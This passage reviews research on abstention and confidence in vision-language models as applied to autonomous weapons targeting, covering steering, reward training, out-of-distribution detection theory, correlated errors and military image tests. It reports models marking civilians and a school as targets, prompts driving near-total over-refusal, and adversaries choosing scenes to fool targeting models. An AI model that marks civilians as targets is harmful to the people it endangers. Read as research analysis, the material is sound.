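*Dr. No* changes the model's activations during use, without changing its parameters. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

The researchers built a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs, all with an "Unanswerable" option. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly declined and others that were more active when it answered correctly. They then chose the top three of each kind and changed the activations while the model processed the prompt:

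$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{abstain}} - v_{\text{answer}})$$

Here each $v$ is the sum of three feature directions, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The value of $g$ is higher when the abstention features are already active, which should limit needless refusals.

With steering, LLaVA declined to answer 50.3% of the unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rates rose from 35.2% to 38.7%, a little above the 37.3% for self-evaluation. Steering with the raw activations raised it to 38.2%, so much of the gain didn't depend on the dictionary.

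The benefit of steering depended on why the question couldn't be answered. On MM-UPD, steering raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question didn't fit the image, and from 37.2% to 45.5% when the options didn't fit the question. When the correct option was missing, the share with steering was only 30.2%. A prompt that encouraged the model to abstain did better than steering in the last two cases, with 50.5% and 37.7%. But on UNK-VQA, the same prompt made the model decline almost every question, and it answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly.

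How the method selects examples may explain part of this. Its source questions included some with the correct option removed, but the researchers used only unanswerable questions that the model had already declined to answer. The resulting features therefore come from questions the model already recognizes as unanswerable, and may help less with those it fails to recognize, which lead to missed deferrals.

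The researchers conclude that different kinds of gap have different signals, and that no single direction controls whether a model abstains. Pramono and colleagues, however, found a single direction that worked across several kinds of simulated video. Both findings can be true if some kinds of gap share a signal and others don't, but an engineer would have to test each kind that a weapon might encounter.

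### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for declining. In a common version, called GRPO, the model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the size of the push is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

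Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. If a model gives two right answers, seven wrong ones and one "I don't know", the mean score is −0.5. "I don't know" scores above the mean, so training makes it more likely. If the model gives eight right answers, one wrong one and one "I don't know", the mean is 0.7, and training makes "I don't know" less likely.

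This reward has an advantage over training on "answerable" and "unanswerable" labels because it teaches the model to decline whatever it tends to get wrong, which could include misread scenes. But if the model calls a stretcher a rifle in all ten replies, every reply earns −1, none is above the mean, and the model learns nothing from that image. This training therefore misses consistent misreadings for the same reason that sampling does, unless the model sometimes declines by chance or the developers add examples of declining.

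Much of the work on such rewards concerns text. *TIAR* (2026) modifies the reward used in GRPO. The models in its comparison declined 96% to 100% of questions whose answers nobody knows, but only about 46% of questions with a false premise. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for correctly naming the missing information. This would be more useful to an operator than "I don't know", because an operator who reads "the hands are behind the wall" knows to seek another view.

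*Knowing What Not to Answer* describes small open VLMs trained first on examples and then with GRPO. They became much better at declining or correcting faulty questions and largely kept their performance on answerable ones. The benchmark also includes requests that mix faulty and answerable questions, which models handle less well. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CAP*, used reinforcement learning to set the acceptable level of risk case by case instead of applying one threshold to every case.

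A model that refuses more often hasn't necessarily become better at recognizing missing evidence. Suresh and colleagues found that several kinds of further training increased refusals more than steering did, but some of the resulting replies combined refusal language with an attempted answer. A weapon's software might not be able to handle a reply like "I can't be certain, but he is holding a rifle".

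Prompts alone can also have large effects. Suresh and colleagues found that an instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered", with no mention of evidence, raised refusals of unanswerable questions by 18 to 41 percentage points in the three models they tested. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it, without changing the wording, switched 14% to 24% of replies from answering to refusing or the reverse. The image was the same each time, so these decisions depended on something other than the evidence. A weapon's designers could keep the prompt constant, but they would have to repeat their tests after any change to it.

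### How many correct answers abstention costs

A model that learns to decline questions may start declining some that it used to answer correctly. Average accuracy can hide this if the model also corrects other errors. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted these changes separately.

The experiment added abstention in different ways to a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that had already learned to answer multiple-choice questions. One method, ReFrain, uses a probe on the scores of all possible first words of the reply. If the probe's score falls below a threshold, the software replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang used a separate set of questions to find the highest threshold that kept the loss of correct answers within a limit of either zero or 0.5% of the answerable questions.

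The table shows results for 5,052 unanswerable and 5,626 answerable questions. The starting model answered about 4,900 of the answerable ones correctly.

| | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP (training with an image-text matching signal) | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
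| Further training on examples of abstention | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

With the same 0.5% budget, the probe again outperformed a simpler score, catching 74.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 59.3% for a threshold on the probability of the most likely first word. The scores of the less likely words evidently carry a good deal of information.

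ReFrain's budget protects correct answers, which suits an assistant whose users depend on them. A weapon's designers would probably care more about catching unanswerable questions. Compared with the 0.5% budget, the default threshold loses 290 more correct answers but catches about 915 more unanswerable questions. Nearly half of this test's questions are unanswerable. If only 1% of a weapon's cases were, then in 10,000 cases the default threshold would catch about 18 more of the 100 unanswerable ones but cause about 510 more needless deferrals. It would be the better choice if a missed deferral were more than about 28 times as bad as a needless one, which is well below the ratio of 100 in the school bus example.

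The experiment doesn't show how many misreadings ReFrain would stop, because it gives no credit for replacing a wrong answer to an answerable question.

### Which gains survive a new test

Success on questions that other people made in a different way is the best evidence that a method has learned more than the style of one benchmark. He and Chen ran this test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table gives the AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Of the four methods, only Rep2Act and the first-word probe were trained on VAD-R.

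| | VAD-R | TUBench | UNK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep2Act | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| First-word probe | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Most of Rep2Act's advantage disappears on the new tests. Semantic entropy also does worse on them, although it was not trained on VAD-R, so the tests themselves must cause part of the drop. TUBench includes geometry, tables and computer code, which may be too hard for such a small model. But the trained methods drop about twice as far, to nearly the same level as the untrained ones. Much of what they learned was probably specific to the kind of question in VAD-R.

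Using TUBench's own prompts, Rep2Act reached an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 53.3% for detecting unanswerable questions. He and Chen point out that this is higher than the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, two much larger but older models. However, about half of TUBench's questions are unanswerable, so a system that declined every question would score about 65%, higher than all three.

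ReFrain did better on new material. Zhang kept the probe and thresholds fixed and tested it on 228 new questions about diagrams, each in several versions with the options in a different order. The starting model declined 21.7% of the unanswerable versions. ReFrain with the 0.5% budget declined 66.1% and lost no correct answers. Further training on abstention reached 71.0%, but it lost four correct answers and corrected five errors.

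The images were new, but the questions were made unanswerable in the same three ways as in training: removing the correct option, replacing all the options or swapping the image. Removing the correct option left three real options instead of the four in the answerable versions, so counting the options would have been enough to detect it. He and Chen's text-only classifier had already exposed such clues in MM-UPD, the source of all three methods. Only 43 of the 228 new questions had a swapped image. The probe may have learned to detect altered lists of options, which would not help in a weapon that uses the same question for every frame.

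The simulated videos better support a general signal, because probes transferred between kinds of missing evidence, and a probe trained on walls couldn't succeed on other kinds by detecting walls. All of those videos came from one simulator, though. The results make it likely that models compute something about missing evidence, but a detector trained on one collection of images will probably need retraining for another.

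New training may not need many examples. Rep2Act learned from 1,226 questions and ReFrain's probe from 1,354, so a developer with access to a model's internal computation could fit a new probe for each camera and type of terrain. Collecting the examples would be harder, because the developer would need images that the model misreads, such as a stretcher it mistakes for a rifle, and someone who knows what the images show to label them.

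## Does self-assessment hold up in unfamiliar scenes?

A detector that needs retraining for each new collection of images is a problem in war, because a weapon may have to work in places its developers never photographed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and warns that such failures can be hard to detect.

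A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Deferral can survive a shift if the model's confidence falls when it starts to misread scenes. One argument holds that in some scenes it can't fall:

1. The model represents some unfamiliar scenes as familiar ones.
2. Its self-assessment reads the same representation as its answer.
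3. So in those scenes, its self-assessment receives no sign of trouble.

The representation is the set of vectors that the model computes from the image. If $h(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ and the self-assessment is some function $g$ of it, then

$$h(x) = h(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g(h(x)) = g(h(x'))$$

If a stretcher and a rifle produce the same vectors, they get the same confidence, however cleverly engineers design $g$.

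Exact matches are probably rare, but partial overlap also limits detection. A detector that flags a share $a$ of familiar scenes can flag at most $a + \delta$ of unfamiliar ones, where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the two groups of vectors. This distance is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. If $\delta$ is 0.3 and operators can tolerate flags on 5% of familiar scenes, no detector that reads these vectors can flag more than 35% of unfamiliar ones.

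The conclusion therefore follows from the premises. How much it matters depends on how many scenes overlap in this way and on whether the self-assessment has no other information to draw on.

### Strange pictures and new meanings

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) and distinguish two kinds of shift. A covariate shift changes how things look but not what they are, as when a rifle is seen through smoke. A semantic shift introduces things that the training data didn't contain. If the training images included no stretchers, a stretcher is new to the model even when it appears in clear daylight.

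A weapon needs to flag the stretcher, but it should not flag thin smoke if the model can still recognize a rifle through it. Flagging the smoke would only cause a needless deferral, and developers try to make models insensitive to such changes.

### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of neural network can assign almost 100% confidence to its predictions on inputs that look nothing like its training data. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

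Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The result eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The gap between two scores now grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Suppose that the scores of two classes are $0.3\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10$ the gap is 1, and the network gives the leading class a probability of 73%. At $\alpha = 100$ the gap is 10, and the probability is 99.995%, although the network has learned nothing about such inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, as temperature scaling does, only delays the effect.

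The theorem holds for almost every direction under the mild assumption that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which is a much bigger restriction. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. VLMs also typically contain attention and normalization steps that aren't piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

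Developers can also reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on images of noise. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of pictures, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score dominates far from the training data, and proves that this keeps confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high there. But both methods are for inputs far from the training data, and a stretcher that the model represents as a rifle is close to it.

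### What a detector can learn without examples

Nobody can collect examples of everything a weapon might encounter. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a system trained only on familiar classes can learn to classify members of those classes and flag everything else. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest error possible with its permitted classifiers. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

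Their first impossibility result concerns overlap. Suppose that rifles and stretcher poles produce the same vector, and that a share $\alpha$ of the scenes with this vector are stretchers. Answering "rifle" is wrong in a share $\alpha$ of cases, and flagging the scene is wrong in $1 - \alpha$. The lowest possible error is therefore

$$\min(\alpha,\ 1-\alpha)$$

The better choice depends on $\alpha$, but the training images contain no stretchers and so give no information about $\alpha$. The algorithm therefore has to make the same choice whether stretchers are rare or common. For any fixed choice, the error plotted against $\alpha$ is a straight line. The lowest possible error rises to a peak at $\alpha = 0.5$ and then falls, so no straight line can match it everywhere. The theorem assumes that the permitted set includes one classifier that handles all the familiar data correctly and one,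 possibly different, that flags all the unfamiliar data.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, detection can remain unlearnable if the classifiers have limited complexity, in a technical sense, and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. Without overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but so many are possible that this probably helps little in practice.

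*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, proves similar results for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar scenes are, so not knowing their frequency can't be the whole problem. But detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

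These are worst-case results, and a particular detector may do well on the scenes it is used on. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which roughly allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. Such a guarantee would be less useful to a weapon's developers, because they might not know when they had collected enough data.

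### Detectors that answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors do not measure what they should, which is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.

Some methods for detecting unfamiliar images measure how far an image's vector lies from those of the training images. This fails if the model never learned to tell the new thing from a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the vectors for the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance measure separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

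Other detectors measure how uncertain the model is about which label to choose. But a model can be unsure about a familiar picture and certain about an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues found high uncertainty on ordinary ImageNet pictures that contain several objects, where more than one label is right. In their tests on 14 networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

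The obvious remedies have limits:

- Adding an "anything else" class works if the unfamiliar things resemble the examples used to train it. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers could recognize bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be uncertain on a large collection of odd images improved detection on most tests. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.
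- Measuring epistemic uncertainty, for example by comparing several separately trained networks, can work less well as training data grow. With enough familiar examples, there is little doubt left about how to classify familiar things, and the networks may agree about a new one too.

Larger models are better at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones. To see how much information the models' vectors contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both kinds of image, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with vectors from the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new objects was below 0.95. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which may be too strong, since a nonlinear classifier or one that uses earlier layers might do better.

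In a large model, most of the new objects were distinguishable from familiar ones. But the best practical detector did worse than the linear classifier, mainly because nobody knew beforehand which features to examine. The features that worked best for one set of new objects often worked poorly for another.

Most of these experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of classes. A VLM has been trained on captions for a vast range of things and can answer with any word, such as "stretcher", so fewer scenes should be entirely new to it. But a weapon's software may bring the problem back by limiting the VLM to one question, "Is this person armed?", and two answers, "yes" or "no".

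Even a perfect novelty detector would cause some needless deferrals and miss some errors, because a model may interpret a new kind of vehicle correctly and misinterpret a familiar one.

### Evidence that is missing and evidence that is unused

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) finds that when VLMs misread attributes such as colour, material and shape, their vectors usually contain the evidence for the right answer. The researchers used a probe to look for this evidence in the models' layers, and estimate that it was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Allowing for mistakes by the probe, they put the lower bounds at 77.5% and 61.0%. The argument against self-assessment would be very damaging if most misreadings happened because the evidence was missing.

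By these figures, missing evidence accounts for at most 39% of Qwen's errors and 22.5% of LLaVA's. This is encouraging for deferral, because a detector might find evidence that the model didn't use in its answer. But the researchers knew the correct attribute and could look for it, whereas a weapon's detector would have to identify a conflict between the answer and the evidence without knowing the correct answer. Errors about the colour or shape of a known object may also have different causes from errors about an unfamiliar object.

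A model's self-assessment sometimes fails to use the evidence in its vectors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six cases in which three separately trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. The image encoders had registered the relevant part of the picture, but this had little effect on the answers. The researchers picked these cases because all three models had failed, so the cases show that such errors occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

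Yang and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence often hardly depends on its written description of the image. Changing the description left Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence probabilities almost unchanged in 64% to 73% of comparisons, and in 70% to 79% after calibration training. Stated confidence must then depend mostly on the question, the image vectors and the answer, as the argument assumes.

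The argument therefore seems right about a minority of errors and too pessimistic about the rest. In many scenes, the model's vectors contain a sign of trouble that the confidence score may not reflect.

### Confidence before and after a shift

Researchers knew before VLMs became common that a model's confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers' uncertainty estimates get worse as inputs move away from the training data. In a 2020 study of selective prediction for text, Kamath and colleagues found that a question-answering model was overconfident on questions from unfamiliar sources, and that a small second model was better at deciding when to answer if its training included some unfamiliar questions.

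Ferdous made the comparison with a VLM by darkening the food photographs and adding noise. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-2B. Token confidence is the average probability of the words in the model's answer.

| Brightness | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
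| 15% | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

At 15% brightness, the model did no better than guessing among the four options. Its accuracy had fallen by 77 percentage points, but its average stated confidence had fallen by only 3 and its token confidence by 6. The AUROC of token confidence was no longer clearly better than chance. A second model, SmolVLM, failed in much the same way. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.54.

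The first two rows are each based on a single error, but the last is based on about 78. Token confidence remained useful under blur, compression, glare and rotation, but accuracy never fell below 87% in those tests. In this experiment, self-assessment held up under the mild shifts but failed under the severe one.

The model is unlikely to have failed because it can't represent darkness internally, since dark pictures look very different from bright ones. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model sees the image. In a weapon, a light meter could do this without relying on the model's vectors, but it wouldn't help if the model misread a stretcher in daylight.

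Larger models have shown a similar weakness. Ferdous describes an experiment in which Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) tested three models that are now old, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Calibration error rose with the amount of noise, blur or compression. The models stayed overconfident, although those that refused more often were better calibrated. In video, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that confidence thresholds appeared to work on familiar material, but that confidence fell too little when the researchers degraded the evidence.

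The tests that use damaged pictures cover scenes that look strange. *SIEVES* (2026) covers a wider range, with five benchmarks that include remote sensing, photographs taken by blind people and questions written to make models fail. It notes that the usual benchmarks tend to contain material familiar to recent models, so good selective prediction on them is weak evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

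*SIEVES* measures how many questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit, and argues that scoring the visual evidence behind an answer helps selective prediction carry over to new material. The strictest limit it uses is 1%, more than three times the 0.3% ceiling in the school bus example. For each benchmark, it highlights the lowest limit at which any method answers at least 10% of the questions, which suggests that on some benchmarks the methods could answer very few questions under strict limits.

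Statistical guarantees on a model's error rate may not hold in unfamiliar scenes. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that, with a chosen probability, the error rate among accepted claims stays below a target. The guarantee holds if the new cases are exchangeable with the examples, meaning that shuffling the two together wouldn't change the statistics. A threshold set on daylight images from a forest may admit far more errors on night images from a desert, because the two sets aren't exchangeable.

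### A second model

A second model might detect a mistake that the first one misses in its own output. A weapon could run two VLMs and defer whenever they disagree. This can work even when both models are confident, but only if they make different mistakes.

Researchers often measure shared mistakes by dividing the number of questions that both models get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. If two models make equally many errors and this overlap is $J$, the share of one model's errors that the other also gets wrong is

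$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the overlap for three frontier VLMs on questions about everyday scenes. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 14 models that process text, images and sound, before and after damaging the evidence. The last column shows the formula's results.

| | Overlap | Errors shared with another model |
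|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, three models | 0.32–0.37 | 48–54% |
| Undamaged evidence, 14 models | 0.17 | 29% |
| Damaged text and images | 0.42 | 59% |
| Damaged text, images and sound | 0.49 | 66% |

On undamaged evidence, the 14 models were wrong about 26% of the time on average. If their errors were unrelated, each model would be wrong on about 26% of the examples another model got wrong, and the actual figure is only slightly higher. The errors overlapped more when the evidence was damaged. The number of examples that at least 10 of the models got wrong rose from 17 of 273 with undamaged evidence to 122 with the heaviest damage.

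Some of this increase is inevitable, because models that make more errors will share more of them by chance. But with error rates of roughly 40% under the heaviest damage, chance would lead to about 40% of errors being shared, well short of 66%. The damage also left some examples without their original correct answer. In a sample that people checked, that answer still held in about 85% of cases with the heaviest damage, and human accuracy had fallen from 97% to 76%. Even so, the models' mistakes appear to become more alike as damage increases, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

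In the earlier invented example, a weapon misread 200 of 10,000 encounters. Suppose a second, equally accurate model shares half of those errors, as the frontier models roughly did. Comparing the two models' answers would catch about 100 misreadings and miss the rest, because two models that are both wrong always agree on a yes-or-no question such as "Is this person armed?" The comparison would catch 196 if their errors were independent and 68 if they shared 66% of them. Catching 100 misreadings that neither model flagged as uncertain would still be a considerable gain, possibly with few needless deferrals.

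Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 VLMs on a standard set of questions about photographs. Voting was right 86.70% of the time, compared with 86.29% for the best single model. The gain was small because related models often made the same error and outvoted a correct answer. At least one model was right on 95.06% of the questions, which means that another model had the right answer for about 64% of the questions the best model got wrong. Disagreement can therefore reveal errors that voting can't correct, but deferring whenever any of the 17 models disagreed would also withhold many correct answers.

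*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that the errors of open VLMs on college-level questions were highly correlated when the models shared an architecture, but not when their architectures differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation between models with the same developer or architecture. It found more correlation between accurate models too, which suggests that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

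Different text models can give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. A scene can also have one especially tempting wrong interpretation. For example, a stretcher pole in a soldier's hands might look more like a rifle than like anything else.

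### A different sensor or a narrower range

A second sensor, such as a thermal camera or radar, can supply evidence that the first image lacks. It measures different properties of the scene, so two objects that look alike in visible light may differ in its readings. Adding a sensor addresses the argument more directly than adding a second model that processes the same pixels.

Hein and colleagues suggest using redundant sensors when confidence is low, but a confident misreading would never trigger them, so the second sensor has to run all the time. Its software also needs training on the objects it will encounter, because if neither system was trained on stretchers, both may report a stretcher as a rifle.

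Feeding both sensors into one model may not be best either. When Kang and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, all 14 models were less accurate with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. The reason is unclear, but the result shows that a partly reliable second source can do more harm than a plainly unreliable one. Using two separate systems and having software compare their answers would avoid mixing the evidence, though the systems might disagree more often.

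Commanders can also keep the weapon away from unfamiliar scenes. A weapon restricted to a stretch of open sea will encounter fewer kinds of objects than one in a town. This limit doesn't depend on the model understanding the scene. It also fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion, because a detector built for one setting doesn't have to work in all others.

The conditions in which a weapon is allowed to operate should depend on where developers have tested it, as well as on where its training images came from. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Repeatedly adjusting it to suit the test conditions could make it perform worse in tropical terrain, even though its training included such terrain. Even a weapon kept out of the desert and restricted to forest could still encounter unfamiliar scenes there, such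 as two people carrying a stretcher.

### When an opponent chooses the scene

The figures so far describe scenes that were not chosen to cause errors. In war, an opponent may look for scenes that the model misreads with high confidence and use them repeatedly. A weapon using the model might make such errors in only 0.5% of ordinary encounters, but if an opponent finds one of these scenes and can reproduce it reliably, the weapon may misread it nearly every time. A low ECE or a high AUROC on ordinary scenes doesn't limit how often this happens, because both are averages.

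The model's confidence offers limited protection because the opponent can search for scenes that the model gets wrong with high confidence. If a scene changes the answer but leaves confidence low, the weapon defers, so the opponent discards that scene and keeps looking. The opponent could also target confidence alone, altering ordinary scenes so that confidence drops and the weapon defers constantly.

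Hein and colleagues note that very small changes to an image can alter a classifier's decision. Their training on noise reduced the network's confidence on some, but not all, images designed to deceive it. They wrote in 2018 that most proposed defences had since failed, and that formal guarantees were reasonable only for small networks.

Adding a second model makes deception harder because a scene must mislead both. This helps less if the models share many of their errors, since a scene that misleads one is then more likely to mislead the other. Deceiving a different kind of sensor at the same time should be harder, but an opponent who learns which sensors the weapon carries can plan for those too.

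## What have tests on military images shown?

Two studies from 2026 used military scenes, while most of the experiments on confidence and abstention used exam diagrams, simulated rooms or photographs of everyday things. One tested whether small VLMs recognize vehicles, and the other recorded what large VLMs mark as targets. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026), an article on AI targeting and the law of war, argues that the US Department of Defense has adopted large language models much faster than anyone can test them for real-world use.

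### Small models checking a detector

*Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested VLMs small enough to run on a drone's hardware. The researchers recorded 55 ten-second clips in the video game Battlefield 6, filmed as if from a drone. A simpler model, Grounding DINO, searched each clip for a "military tank" and gave each candidate a confidence score. The software then passed the highest-scoring frame to a VLM. The researchers compared two versions of Qwen3-VL with two of Google's Gemma3, ranging from 4 to 12 billion parameters.

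In the first test, the detector had misclassified 15 trucks, excavators and light armoured vehicles as tanks, and the VLM had to confirm or reject each detection. In the second, the VLM had to classify each of 40 armoured vehicles as operational or destroyed. In the third, it had to distinguish tanks from infantry fighting vehicles, which are lighter and carry troops.

| | False targets rejected (of 15) | Wrecks recognized (of 20) | Intact vehicles recognized (of 20) | Vehicle type right (of 20) |
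|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma3-4B | 12 | 16 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemma3-12B | 14 | 20 | 8 | 14 |

Both Qwen models rejected every false target, even when prompted with the claim that a detector had identified a tank. But with no errors in 15 trials, the true error rate could be as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The first test contained no real tanks, so a model that rejected every target would also have scored 15 out of 15.

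Gemma3-12B classified 12 of the 20 intact vehicles as destroyed, often describing catastrophic damage that wasn't there. Each prompt allowed only two answers, such as "OPERATIONAL" or "DESTROYED", with a brief explanation. There was no "unsure" option or request for a confidence figure, and the published results give only accuracy and response times. The study therefore can't show whether Gemma3-12B was less confident about the 12 vehicles it misclassified.

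Gemma3-12B was right all 8 times it answered "operational" and 20 of the 32 times it answered "destroyed". A developer could use this pattern by deferring every "destroyed" answer, which would catch all 12 errors but also defer 20 correct answers. However, the developer would need labelled test images to find the pattern, and the error rate for each answer would change with the share of wrecks on the battlefield.

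Barkley and colleagues also split the work between two models. The first described three objects from their images, and the second read the descriptions and chose which object a single attack drone should hit. Gemma3-12B chose correctly in one of five scenarios when it filled both roles, and in all five when Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the descriptions.

In one of the failures, the first copy reported an intact tank as destroyed. The second copy treated the tank as a wreck because it never saw the image and the report form had space for the tank's status but not for any doubt about it. A model that assesses only a written report can't detect this kind of misreading unless the text contains some sign of it.

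The tests classified only vehicles, so they did not measure the error that matters most, mistaking a civilian for a combatant. The clips also come from a game, where dust and damage may look different than in real footage. The clips and code are public and the models are open, so anyone could repeat the tests with an "unsure" option and record the output probabilities.

### What large models marked

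Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested much larger models. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and medics. It then asked the models to mark military targets in drone views of the scene. Vals reports that the models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

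In another test, Vals gave models real satellite images of Minab, a city in southern Iran where a primary school stands next to a military complex. American missiles reportedly hit the school in February 2026. The images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and the complex, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Vals asked each model to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, and sometimes limited it to three targets. A response counted as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

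Each model received the request 32 times. According to *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of those trials, more than any other model, and OpenAI's models never marked it. All the trials used the same school, so they don't show how often Opus 5.5 would mistake schools in general.

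OpenAI's zero is also hard to interpret. A model may leave a school unmarked because it recognizes the school, because it is unsure, or because it refuses to mark any targets. OpenAI's models usually marked no targets in the drone test. GPT-6 Astra marked at least one in 6% of responses and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%, compared with 71% for Opus 5.5. These figures come from Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report on the study.

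How often a model marks targets can also change greatly between versions. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Better image recognition is unlikely to explain the increase. The researchers link it to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

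Refusal and abstention are therefore easy to confuse in this study. A model refuses when it objects to the task, even if the image is clear, and abstains when it lacks the evidence to answer. In another experiment, models reported whether people were visible below a drone, and strikes followed their positive reports. Opus 5.5 eventually declined to continue because its answers seemed to serve as confirmation before strikes on people. It had apparently identified the people correctly, so a score of its confidence that someone was there would have given no reason to stop.

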